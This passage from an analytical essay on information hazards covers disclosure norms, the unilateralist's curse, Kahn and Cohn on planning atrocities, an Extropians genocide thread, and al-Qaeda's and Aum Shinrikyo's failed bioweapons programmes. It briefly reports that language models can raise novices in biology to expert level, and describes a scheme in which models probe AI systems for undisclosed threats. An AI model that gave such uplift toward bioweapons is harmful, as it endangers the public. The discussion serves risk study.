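Lewis and colleagues want scientists to look for possible hazards before starting work, when they can still change the plan. They compare a catastrophic attack to a puzzle in which a piece is less dangerous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous. That piece may be a technique or a broadly useful innovation, not only an experimental result. This is why Lewis doubted Turchin's division between strategy and technical detail.

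Lewis and colleagues then ask how much the information would help good and bad actors, and recommend disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones relative to the good. Scientists could check who gets access, avoid pointing out how someone might misuse a finding, or rely on jargon that only professionals understand. Lewis and colleagues admit that such barriers may not last, and jargon has become a weaker one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI language models can enable people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level.

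When it is unclear how serious a hazard is, Lewis and colleagues usually favour caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. Their argument is less convincing when defenders need the information to find out whether the hazard is real. In one of their cases, researchers withheld data on an apparently untreatable toxin, and other laboratories later found that existing treatments worked against it.

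### Lewis's reply to Turchin

Lewis agreed with Turchin that people should disclose a potential hazard only when the benefits outweigh the harm, but he thought Turchin had underestimated the harm and overestimated the benefits.

Turchin had argued that a rogue state's secret service would already have thought of anything an amateur could. Lewis answered that many plausible attackers are nothing like a secret service, and that an ordinary terrorist might miss a fairly simple insight but learn it from someone else. Lewis also thought that effective altruists had a good record of coming up with new and important ideas, so they might well come up with a dangerous one. Turchin had also suggested that so much hazardous material was already public that it would be difficult to make matters worse. Lewis couldn't see how anyone could be confident enough of this to base a strategy on it. Another commenter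 added that if the world had not yet reached that point, a policy of openness would get it there sooner.

Lewis thought that delaying the harm as long as possible is usually more important than publishing an idea before someone less responsible does. He made an exception for the rare case in which one knows that the other person is about to publish, not just that they might.

Lewis thought that public discussion has little benefit beyond that of a private warning. In biology, the people who can reduce a particular risk are usually few and easy to identify, so one should at least try telling them first. People deciding which risks to work on can generally manage with information that is less hazardous. Public discussion also brings alarmism and ill-judged remarks that can damage relations with scientists.

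Lewis cited coordinated disclosure in computer security in support of his approach. But Schneier thought such disclosure depended on researchers being able to threaten to publish, and under Lewis's approach a biologist whose warning goes unanswered cannot make that threat. Lewis knew that officials might not act, and wrote in comments on the post by Crawford and colleagues that the main difficulty with policy ideas is getting the relevant officials, scientists and companies to adopt them.

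Lewis's own rule was to try not to come up with anything "novel and potentially dangerous", and not to publish it if he did. An idea counts as novel if a relatively uninformed attacker wouldn't know it, even if experts would. The rule covers drawing attention to an obscure finding in the scientific literature, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard. It also covers remarking that nobody is discussing the misuse of some technology, even without giving an example. Turchin's strategic discussion would often break this rule.

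The words "coming up with" make this a rule about thinking as well as publishing. Lewis defended it by comparing amateur brainstorming with the work of a *red team*, a group assigned to think like an adversary so that an organisation can find and fix its weaknesses. Professionals usually do this work, with a particular decision in mind and exceptional care over security, and they seldom publish the results. Lewis argued that people looking for weaknesses everyone shares should take at least as many precautions as an organisation takes over its own. He thought non-professionals would do less good, since they know fewer people who could fix what they find, and create more danger, since they have less practice in handling hazards. He did almost no work of this kind himself, preferring questions such as how disease surveillance was likely to improve.

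The comparison is a good argument against doing such work on a public list, but a weaker one against doing it at all. Organisations pay for red teams because these teams find problems that would otherwise go unfixed.

Turchin replied that the exchange had made him more cautious, but he thought the idea of information hazards looked arrogant from outside. It seemed to assume that an armchair futurist could invent a dozen ways to destroy the world while a rogue state's professional scientists had to search obscure forums for inspiration. That is a fair criticism of anyone who worries mainly about rogue states, but Lewis's argument requires only that some attackers be less inventive than the people on the forum. Turchin made this more plausible by adding that he thought a future attacker was more likely to be a deranged forum commenter than a North Korean officer, and such a commenter would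 already be reading the list.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most members of a mailing list judge well, the one who most overrates the benefit of sharing an attack idea can make it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any one of many people can act alone and the result affects them all. The name comes from the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

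In their model, everyone wants to do what is best for the world. Each person estimates the value of an action, such as publishing an idea, and each estimate contains a random error. Suppose that the action would really do harm, and that each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

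Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that even if 24 people have thought of a hazard and kept quiet, the 25th can still spread it. Suppose 25 well-meaning and reasonably careful people each have a 4 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all stay silent is 0.96^25, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 per cent. With 100 people it would be 98 per cent.

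The result changes a good deal if the 25 people think alike or consult others:

| How the 25 people decide (figures invented) | Chance that the idea gets out |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, with independent errors | 64% |
| They all share one judgement half the time and are independent otherwise | 34% |
| They always share one judgement | 4% |
| Each asks a different outsider, equally reliable and independent, and publishes only if the outsider agrees | 3.9% |
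| They hold a majority vote, with independent errors | About 2 in a trillion |

Members of one mailing list read the same things and argue with the same people, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the 64 per cent figure too high. But correlation also makes other members' advice less useful, because if all 25 share a blind spot, a vote among them will confirm the mistake. An outsider's opinion is more useful, and getting it need not spread the idea far, since only members who want to publish have to ask. In this example, that is one person on average.

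Asking for advice means revealing the secret to somebody, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest methods that need no communication. A person can assume that his estimate is the highest in the group and demand a larger expected benefit before he acts. Or he can imagine a vote among everyone able to publish, and publish only if he expects a majority to approve. Under their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", he may still believe that the majority is wrong.

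The same mathematics applies when any one person can veto a post. If a useful warning needs the approval of all 25 people, and each has a 4 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 64 per cent chance that somebody blocks it. Something similar seems to happen when reviewers check papers for hazards before publication. In proceedings published by the National Academies, a speaker named Diggans said that such reviewers' opinions ranged widely, and that those with the lowest tolerance for risk could have an outsized influence because authors removed information until everyone was satisfied. A list that asks its members to consult before posting should therefore not give every adviser a veto.

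Bostrom and colleagues also discuss a historical objection, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with the same clearance would presumably have voted against leaking them. People may remember unilateral action more readily when it turns out well, but Bostrom and colleagues accept that it may have done more good than harm overall, by offsetting too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more firmly, and notes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

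Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks that institutions often catch individual mistakes. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to detect such problems. The curse is more serious for rare disasters, new technologies and poorly regulated activities, where society lacks such safeguards. Attack scenarios on public lists fit this description well, since posts reach readers without any check.

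### What ten more years of secrecy are worth

If somebody will eventually publish an idea anyway, keeping quiet only delays its spread. Bakerlee and Alexanian tried to estimate the value of that delay. They imagine a new biological weapon design that accounts for 5 per cent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody mentions it now, it will become widely known in exactly ten years, leaving attackers 20 years to use it. If someone publishes it today, they will have 30 years. Publishing therefore increases exposure by half and, assuming risk grows in proportion to exposure, increases the risk from this design by half too.

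Bakerlee and Alexanian conclude that early publication could add "2.5 percentage points" to the total 30-year risk, but the correct figure is 2.5 per cent of that risk. The design accounts for 5 per cent of the total risk, and publishing early adds half as much again. If the total risk is 10 per cent, the design accounts for 0.5 percentage points of it, and early publication adds 0.25 points, raising the total to 10.25 per cent. The increase would be 2.5 percentage points only if the total risk were already 100 per cent.

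The corrected figure is still large for a single publication. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, raising its probability by 0.25 percentage points adds 250,000 expected deaths.

The example also leaves out any benefit to defenders. Under its assumptions, publishing today would add no risk overall if it led to defences that cut the yearly risk from this design by a third, since 30 years at two-thirds of the risk equal 20 years at the full risk. That would be a lot to expect when the threat is very hard to block. Bakerlee and Alexanian add that the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment, often work against many threats and don't depend on knowing about this one. A private warning might also bring some of the benefit without adding the extra ten years of risk.

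Ten years may be a realistic delay for some ideas. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that some ideas which look obvious afterwards were slow to appear. Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did. The shrinking disclosure deadlines suggest that the delay in software is now far shorter, which makes early publication less harmful. If somebody else would publish the design in one year instead of ten, early publication adds only a year to 29 years of exposure, or about 3 per cent of the risk from this design.

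### Careless readers and the harm done by secrecy

Jones and the people who answered him worried about terrorists. The scheme in *Bioinfohazards* adds people who mean no harm but take risks:

| | Reaches a malicious person | Reaches a careless person |
|---|---|---|
| A general idea | He thinks of an attack he would otherwise have missed | He tries something out or develops it in public without seeing the danger |
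| Details of how to do it | He can carry out an attack he already had in mind | He gains the means to cause an accident |

Careless people can also deliberately do things that others have rejected. New Zealand's authorities believe that farmers smuggled an animal disease into the country in 1997 and released it to control pests. The government had already refused an application to use it. Some readers are risky only because they pass information on. For example, a journalist who wants to credit a discovery may spread the method along with the warning. Crawford and colleagues also warn that presenting a real risk poorly can make people dismiss it later, even when someone explains it properly.

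Crawford and colleagues give the harms of secrecy just as much attention, because they think effective altruists neglect them:

- **Lost progress.** Defenders can't build on work they never see, and politicians don't pay for protection against dangers that voters haven't heard of.
- **Dangerous work continues.** In 1972 a graduate student told other students about an experiment her laboratory was considering. Someone warned her supervisor about dangers that the laboratory had not fully thought through.
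- **Workers don't see the whole.** When a project divides its work into small secret steps, each person may do something harmless and never learn what the steps produce together.
- **Talented people stay away.** A graduate who finds no discussion of the worst biological risks may decide that nobody takes them seriously and choose another career.
- **Suppression backfires.** Members who dislike a forum's strict rules may start a new forum with hardly any.

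Several of these harms grow slowly and have no obvious victim, so someone deciding about a single post tends to overlook them. But most of them come from general secrecy about a field. A rule against publishing new attack ideas would still have let the student mention her laboratory's plans to a few colleagues.

Crawford and colleagues complain that people shut down conversations about biology by crying "info hazard", even when the information is already available. Lewis answered that people are often discreet mainly for other reasons, since the field is old and politically sensitive, and inexperienced newcomers can easily alienate the people whose help they need. One of the authors replied that people had cut short several of her conversations about disease even when she was careful, and that many of them understood the "infohazard meme" better than the subject. Lewis's explanation is plausible,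 but it rather supports her complaint. Protecting a community's reputation may be a good reason for tact, but people with that reason shouldn't call it an information hazard.

### A rule whose reasons are secret

The most serious objection to a rule of silence is that someone who stops a discussion because it is hazardous can also refuse to explain why, since the explanation might be hazardous too. Outsiders then can't tell a sound warning from a mistaken one, newcomers can't learn what is safe to discuss, and nobody can correct an expert who is too cautious. Experts also disagree about how open to be. *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects the views of biosecurity experts. One answer is headed "Discuss threats more openly to reduce risks", while another recommends handling information sensitively for the sake of diplomacy.

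Bakerlee and Alexanian concede much of this. They respond to the complaint that such norms are awful for the way a community thinks with "Agreed, it's awful." But they argue that newcomers lose less than they might fear, because historical cases are enough for most decisions about what to work on. Anyone can also examine the general arguments for caution, including the unilateralist's curse, without knowing any secrets, though these arguments aren't enough to establish that a particular idea is dangerous.

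Scientists can sometimes publish a hazardous finding together with their reasons for doing so. The impact statement in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* calls the paper's result a potential attention hazard because it shows that AI models can lower a barrier to dangerous work. It defends publication by arguing that concealment would obscure a rapidly changing risk and hold back safeguards. Because the reasoning was published, readers can judge it for themselves.

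When the details need protection, vetted outsiders can check them. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. This depends on choosing the right people, and Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that vetting is difficult, citing Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow.

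*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) suggests a more unusual way to help judge whether a secret is still worth keeping. A biologist who privately knows of a threat could train an AI model to recognise it. Other models would question a new AI system at length, and the trained model would check the transcripts and alert the biologist if the threat appeared. If a widely available system readily produced the idea, keeping it secret would no longer offer much protection.

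*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring a committee to approve any decision to withhold research material as an information hazard. The committee must write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether removing some details would be enough, how much it will disclose, and when it will reconsider. A public log records the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the members who signed. Others can challenge the decision, the committee's independence or a restriction that outlasts its review date.

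This would make it harder to justify secrecy with a vague claim of danger, and it would keep a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect. Outsiders would still have to trust the committee about the threat, and an attacker might learn from the public log where to look. The procedure also works only if somebody can hold the material back while the committee deliberates. On an unmoderated public list, the author alone decides whether to consult anyone, and the other members see the idea only after he posts it.

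## The case that planning atrocities on paper is itself wrong

Lewis and the other advocates of caution worry about who will read an attack scenario. Some people object to worst-case brainstorming for reasons that would apply even if nobody else ever read the plan. They say that calm calculation about mass death disrespects the people who would die, desensitizes the people who do it, and turns an unthinkable act into an option. Evidence can't settle whether the exercise is disrespectful, but the other two claims are predictions about people and could turn out to be false.

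### Kahn and his critics

Herman Kahn, a physicist who advised the US Department of Defense, became the best-known target of these objections when he published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. The book was based on twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and covered how nuclear wars might begin, be fought and end. It sold 30,000 copies, according to Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*, a sympathetic selection of Kahn's writings from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded. Kahn upset the American public because he "nonchalantly mentioned casualties in the tens of millions", in the words of a Times Higher Education review, *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth*.

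In 1961 James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of Scientific American, reviewed Kahn's book there as "a moral tract on mass murder: how to plan it, how to commit it". He added that it taught readers how to escape the consequences and justify the crime. Shapley writes in *Promise and Power*, a biography of the defence secretary Robert McNamara, that the review stung Kahn deeply. Newman also accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality", a phrase quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*. Part of Newman's charge is about an information hazard, since somebody may follow a manual for murder. But a justification of mass murder would be objectionable even if nobody acted on it.

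Kahn gave his best-known answer in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), where he wrote that nuclear war might seem immoral, insane or hideous, "but it is not impossible" (quoted in the Kirkus Reviews review of the book). Refusing to think about a danger does not reduce it. This is a good answer to people who want nobody to study nuclear war, but a critic can accept that somebody must study it and still object to how Kahn studied it.

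In the journal Worldview, William Lee Miller called Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* amoral rather than immoral, and wrote that "a certain awe" should surround such matters. Kahn (1961) largely agreed about the awe in a letter, but said that some people must suspend it long enough to find out what they are talking about. He thought it hard to do research "in a cathedral atmosphere". He also disputed that the book would dull its readers, asking whether anyone would expect a treatise on cancer surgery to make people indifferent to pain because the author did not keep repeating that the purpose was to save lives.

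The comparison with surgery suits Kahn's work on civil defence, because he meant that work to save the people whose deaths he was estimating. It suits his work on nuclear strikes less well, because a surgeon does not plan to kill other people to save the patient. Kahn also weakened his case by quoting Miller's remark that clergymen "become insensitive to holiness" by constantly handling holy things. He took it to mean that nobody can work in a state of high awe, but it also means that people lose their awe by doing the work.

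### Counting the dead

Kahn believed that in the early 1950s the public had trouble distinguishing between a war that killed 2 million people and one that killed 100 million, but had learned to by the end of the decade. A critic might call this change a moral decline, but a planner who refuses to compare the two wars treats the additional 98 million deaths as if they didn't matter.

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to such comparisons in his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. He complained that a utilitarian would have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one. His complaint is about someone deciding whether to commit a massacre, but someone building shelters to protect people from one ought to care about the extra person. So whether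 counting the dead is disrespectful seems to depend on why someone is counting.

Kahn asked his readers whether a country's leaders might rationally find nuclear war "the least undesirable of the available alternatives". He was partly warning Americans about what Soviet leaders might decide, but if the reasoning was sound, it applied to American leaders too. So critics had good grounds to fear that he was making nuclear war an option.

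But his calculations also led him to reject some of the bloodier options. He thought that a promise to kill every Soviet citizen in retaliation for an attack was "far too destructive", and that using nuclear weapons against a small non-nuclear country was almost unthinkable. Shapley writes that McNamara adopted theories of limited nuclear war, and the controlled bombing of North Vietnam, to keep the emotions of war in check. The United States bombed North Vietnam but did not fight a limited nuclear war. This record doesn't show whether calm planning made war more or less likely.

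### Cohn's year among the strategists

In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), the social scientist Carol Cohn studied how this kind of planning affects the planners. She attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy with 47 other college teachers in the summer of 1984, then spent a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control. She worked as a participant observer, studying the group by joining in its life. She went to lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

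She had expected the men to be cold-blooded but found them "unusually endowed with charm, humor, intelligence, concern, and decency". But their language shocked her. They called dead civilians "collateral damage" and spoke of "clean bombs", which release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation. They also used sexual and domestic images. An officer on a submarine invited visitors to "pat the missile", and the men called the president's plan for producing new warheads "the shopping list". She thought such images made the work bearable, but did not claim that they revealed the men's motives.

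Cohn decided that softer words were only part of the problem, because the theory itself was about weapons and not people. Her best example comes from a magazine article in which the columnist Charles Krauthammer imagined two countries whose missiles carry one warhead each. It takes about two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo, so a country that fired 1,000 missiles would destroy only 500. Krauthammer concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". Cohn pointed out that the victim's homeland would have suffered about a thousand nuclear explosions, while the aggressor's would be untouched.

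A strategist could answer that the calculation is about incentives. Strategists count missiles to find an arrangement in which neither side gains by striking first, and they want one to keep people alive. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but not of the phrase "worse off", which is false of the people in both countries.

When Cohn asked questions in ordinary English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she used their terms, they gave her long, informative answers. But their vocabulary had no word for "peace". The closest term was "strategic stability", and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist. She also found the terms fun to use, and the more she used them, the less nuclear war frightened her. She found that she could talk about the weapons for days "without once thinking about the people who would be incinerated by them". She would get excited about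 a new military argument for promising not to use nuclear weapons first, then a day or two later be horrified that she had forgotten the moral argument.

A study by one participant observer can show that something happens and suggest how. Cohn's is fairly good evidence that training in strategy *can* numb people, because it affected her even though she opposed American nuclear policy, expected the euphemisms and had resolved to resist them. People with fewer defences could presumably be affected too. Other newcomers told her that after a while "you stop hearing it".

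But a study of this kind can't show how often it happens or how long it lasts. Cohn observed one centre, had no comparison group and measured nothing before or after. She did not report what students at each stage of training told her, which might have shown whether they changed. She was also her own main case, so nobody could check her account of her own thinking. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists* (2023), people often cite Cohn's article but have done little of the analysis it might have prompted.

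Larkin (2025) has since reported much the same change in herself in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*. She read Cohn as a student in 2016, went into nuclear studies, and became "inoculated" to the language despite the warning. She has caught herself feeling frustrated with outsiders who recoil from it. Since she had read Cohn first, she may have learned to describe her experience in Cohn's terms. But she also writes that the closest thing to a fistfight she ever saw among nuclear professionals was over the morality of civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear war, so at least some of them still cared.

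Neither of them shows that desensitised planners make worse decisions. Cohn suspected that officials mostly chose weapons for other reasons, then used the experts' language as "a gloss" to justify those choices. If so, the language does less to create options than her readers might suppose, though it may still make a bad choice easier to defend. Larkin lists as an open question whether sanitised language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

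Both women also spent months or years among professionals whose respect they could earn only by speaking the language. Someone who reads one attack scenario on a mailing list gets nothing like that training. The worry is more serious for regulars, who may discuss catastrophes with the same people for years.

### Bradbury's calculation

On 16 September 2001, ten days before Jones asked the Extropians whether to post his idea, Bradbury (2001) asked the same list, in *TERRORISM*, whether genocide was "the logical solution" to terrorism. He expected "a large amount of flak", but thought the list existed for rational discussion of ideas, even repulsive ones.

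He assumed that technologies such as advanced AI and the ending of ageing would eventually prevent about 50 million deaths a year. He then considered a country of about 25 million people that he associated with the attackers. If its people, or those they supported, delayed these technologies by six months, the delay would lead to 25 million deaths (50 million × 0.5), as many as lived in the country. He reasoned that with any longer delay the value of its inhabitants' lives was negative, and that destroying the country "seems justified" if somebody could make the case that the delay would be that long.

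The argument works only if the delay is much longer than six months. It assumes that killing everyone would certainly prevent the delay and cause no other. If the killing had only a one in ten chance of preventing the delay, it would save an expected 2.5 million lives, a tenth of the number killed, and the delay would have to be five years for the two figures to match. By Bradbury's own reckoning, another 4 million people would die for each month that the resulting war held up research.

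Several members disputed these premises. Atkins replied that the 50 million people were dying mostly of causes unrelated to terrorists, so killing the terrorists would hardly speed up the cures. Emlyn O'Regan thought war was more likely to hasten technology than delay it, because governments would spend heavily on research. In *TERRORISM*, Rafal Smigrodzki (2001) asked whether 100 per cent of the population was hostile or perhaps 5, and how many of the others Bradbury would sacrifice. Carlos Gonzalia extended the reasoning to countries that cost money in peacekeeping, aid or bad loans, including his own, and asked whether he should start buying survival gear.

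Mark Walker, a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their results), defended the logic and thought Bradbury had raised a real question about trading lives now for more lives later. But he argued that people could never know enough about the results to act on such a calculation. Mike Lorrey thought it "a rather disgusting thing to say", but accepted that the killing would be justified from a purely rational point of view if it saved more people than it killed.

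Others rejected the calculation whatever the numbers were. Atkins objected to counting lives "as if they are just counters in some game". Yudkowsky wrote that a person may sacrifice his own life but not somebody else's. He allowed exceptions, and said he would in theory support a war to remove governments that sponsored terrorism, even if many civilians died. Sandberg called the post "evil". He thought Bradbury had made a logical mistake by looking only at the first, desirable consequences, and a worse ethical one by supposing that a human life could have negative value. Walker took him for someone who puts rules above consequences. Sandberg (2001) replied in *Das Elend des Transhumanismus* that he was a consequentialist too, and thought that anyone who followed the consequences far enough would arrive at a firm rule against killing people who had not used force.

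### Whether he should have posted it

Some replies objected to the post being on the list at all. Sandberg warned that it would "haunt us all", because it was in the archive and somebody would eventually use it against the group in the press. The writer Damien Broderick agreed, and called the post "vile", though he said its author was "far from" evil. These objections are about reputation, and a private message would have avoided them.

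Atkins and Ken Clements went further. Atkins wrote that such talk was "incredibly corrosive" even if no one acted on it. Clements said that merely suggesting people consider genocide was a crime against humanity, a kind of "conceptual vandalism". He believed the thread had already destroyed the group, but the list carried on for years.

Bradbury apologised to anyone he had upset, but was "shocked and amazed" that people objected to his posting the message. He invited them to criticise his argument as harshly as they liked, as long as they did not say that nobody should hear it. Sandberg replied that he would have attacked the message just as hard if Bradbury had encrypted it and sent it to him alone. He was dismayed that so many critics objected only to the publicity. He thought that members should be free to post anything, "including the most vile hate propaganda", provided that other members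 took responsibility for refuting it.

Sandberg's position is the most defensible of these, because silence would have left the argument unanswered among people it tempted. Jones suggested reading the post as satire, like Jonathan Swift's proposal that the poor should sell their children as food. Sandberg answered that "plenty of people on the list" did not seem averse to the reasoning, and asked his readers to imagine Swift's audience finding cannibalism worth considering. Within two days of the post, a few members were treating genocide as a question that better data might settle, though, as Sandberg observed, they did not write American foreign policy. Their response is some evidence that a calculation can make people willing to discuss an atrocity.

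The thread is weaker evidence of dulling. Later the same day, Bradbury (2001), in *AI's at risk from viral memes ??*, described guilt and empathy as "difficulties associated with being human" that an advanced society need not inherit. He added that people could delete unpleasant means from their collective memory. His calculations may have numbed him, but he may also have held these views before he did them. Jones knew him as kind and generous, and said Bradbury had privately urged him to devote his life to helping starving children.

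### An enemy's attack and one's own

Jones and Bradbury both wrote about mass harm on the same list in the same month. Jones imagined what an enemy might do and wanted to prevent it, while Bradbury argued that his own side might be right to do it. Atkins and Sandberg evidently saw a difference, since both condemned Bradbury's post and within two weeks defended the kind of thinking Jones had done.

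The strongest philosophical objections apply only to Bradbury's kind of scenario. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), G. E. M. Anscombe wrote that anyone who thinks it an open question whether to have an innocent person executed shows "a corrupt mind", and that she did not want to argue with him. Williams also held that a decent person may find some acts unthinkable and refuse even to weigh them as options. Both were writing about people deciding what to do themselves, whereas someone on a red team who works out how a murderer might get into a building is not considering murder.

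Anscombe's view also explains why the replies that dealt only with Bradbury's premises are unsatisfying. Answering only that genocide would not speed up technology suggests that it might be acceptable if it did. But Anscombe's refusal to argue does nothing to dissuade a bystander who finds the calculation persuasive. Sandberg addressed both problems by disputing the premises and also saying that they were beside the point.

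Nuclear deterrence is hard to place on either side of this line. A government that threatens retaliation plans a slaughter of its own that it hopes never to carry out. Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on, if forming it prevents the situation that would call for acting on it. If he was right, planning an act is not wrong simply because the act is. Bradbury can't use this defence, since he was not proposing a threat that would make the killing unnecessary.

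The claim about dulling still applies to people who model an enemy's attack, because it concerns what they get used to, not what they intend. Many of the people Cohn met believed they were preventing a war. The claim about options applies to them less directly, but planning for an enemy's attack can lead to planning one's own. Cohn noticed that analysts who could not know Soviet intentions planned for whatever the Soviets were able to do, and soon assumed the Soviets intended to do it. In April 2002 the Extropians had a similar argument about opponents of technology. Lorrey defended "rational, proportionate force" to protect human life and the future they hoped for. The security consultant Harvey Newstrom replied that Lorrey seemed to mean killing people who had not attacked anyone, and that "our side" would then be the attacker.

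## Do attackers lack ideas, or the ability to carry them out?

Crocker assumed in 2001 that plenty of bad people would think of Jones's attack without help, and Yudkowsky assumed that they wouldn't. Schneier later called such ideas "a dime a dozen", while Lewis thought the idea might be the hardest part. None of them offered much evidence about actual attackers, although some evidence exists.

An attack needs a person who wants to carry it out, has the idea and is able to do it. The number of extra attacks that a post causes is therefore roughly:

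extra attacks = willing readers × share who lacked the idea × share able to carry it out

Because the terms multiply, if one is very small, the others matter little. A post does almost no harm if it gives a new idea to people who cannot use it, or if it gives capable people an idea they already had.

### Al-Zawahiri's message

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter in Kabul, paid $1,100 for two used computers that had been stolen from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell to the Northern Alliance. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one, which held nearly a thousand documents going back to 1997. Cullison described the computers in the Atlantic in 2004, in an article that ArtsJournal (2004) summarises.

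In a message of 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri told al-Qaeda's military chief about a book he had been reading on biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with repeated warnings that they were simple to make. When the Journal reported the message on 31 December 2001, the blogger Steven Den Beste concluded in *Giving the terrorists ideas* (2001) that people should stop publishing such speculation, to avoid "giving them any more good ideas".

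This is the best evidence that warnings can inspire attackers. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had less reason to boast than bin Laden did in his public statements. But the idea was already public. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) quotes Cullison's account of al-Zawahiri's reading list, which included books from 1921, 1949 and 1964. The warnings drew his attention to the idea, which is the kind of risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

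Al-Zawahiri may also have been wrong about where al-Qaeda's interest came from. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, in an article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, note that al-Qaeda had a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the structure it adopted in the early 1990s. Bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. The former CIA director George Tenet thought al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of a 1997 television appearance by the American defence secretary, William Cohen. These accounts can all be partly true, since a group can have a general interest in weapons of mass destruction and still need someone to draw its attention to one kind.

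The programme began in May 1999 with a proposed budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest way to proceed. The first specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to get the material he needed and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, a former army captain with a bachelor's degree, was working at a laboratory in Kandahar when the American invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. The former captain tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the scientist he approached there refused to help. Malaysian police arrested the former captain that December.

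So the warnings gave al-Qaeda an idea that it couldn't use. The claim that caught al-Zawahiri's attention, that the weapons were simple to make, turned out to be false for his organisation. Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, thought that American officials had caused this kind of harm by exaggerating. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), he wrote that their inflated predictions "induced interest in BW [biological weapons] in the wrong audiences". Bostrom's definition of an information hazard wouldn't cover this case, because it includes only true information. Anyone who posts an attack scenario has a reason to make it sound easy, because an easy attack is more alarming, but this also makes the scenario more attractive to an attacker.

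Some dispute that al-Qaeda lacked ability. An American commission concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first estimated. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's task force on the subject, considers al-Qaeda the only group known to have pursued such weapons systematically and over the long term. Sara Harmouch, who runs a defence consultancy, argues that the group had the technical capability and that pressure from the United States and its allies stopped it. She writes in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (2025) that the threat has returned because that pressure has weakened.

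Her explanation fits the years after 2001 better than the years before. Al-Qaeda had more than two years in a safe haven before the invasion and still had trouble finding money, material and competent staff. But two years is a short time for such a project, so the group's failure doesn't show what it could have done in ten.

### Aum Shinrikyo and tacit knowledge

Aum Shinrikyo had most of what al-Qaeda was missing. The cult was rich, had trained scientists and good equipment, and as a registered religion had tax exemptions and some protection from official interference. It spent four years trying to produce and spread two biological agents, and failed with both. Leitenberg found that it never obtained a dangerous strain of either and apparently could not work successfully with the strains it had. Its chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed about twenty people, far fewer than it had hoped.

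Aum's leaders thought of several ways to kill large numbers of people, and when one failed they tried another. This supports Schneier's view that execution is the hard part, and it is better evidence than his contest because Aum's leaders actually wanted to carry out their plans.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, offers an explanation in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She compared American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with Aum's and interviewed scientists from the first two. She argues that the work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill people acquire by doing something and by working beside others who can already do it. Much of it is never written down, so a person can have all the documents and still fail. Even governments with large budgets and many scientists needed years to get results. They did better when teams stayed together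 and talked freely, but secrecy kept people apart. A terrorist group also has to hide from the police, so it should find this harder still.

If she is right, a post on a public list can pass on an idea but very little of the skill needed to use it. This is reassuring only about attacks that need such skill. The attacks of September 2001 needed planning, money and people willing to die, but no scientific breakthrough. *al-Qaeda's TPS Reports* (Kottke, 2004) quotes Cullison's judgement that the attacks came more from al-Qaeda's weaknesses than from its strengths, since the group was poor and its members were fighting among themselves. If Jones's attack was as cheap as he said, the need for tacit knowledge may have offered little protection against it.

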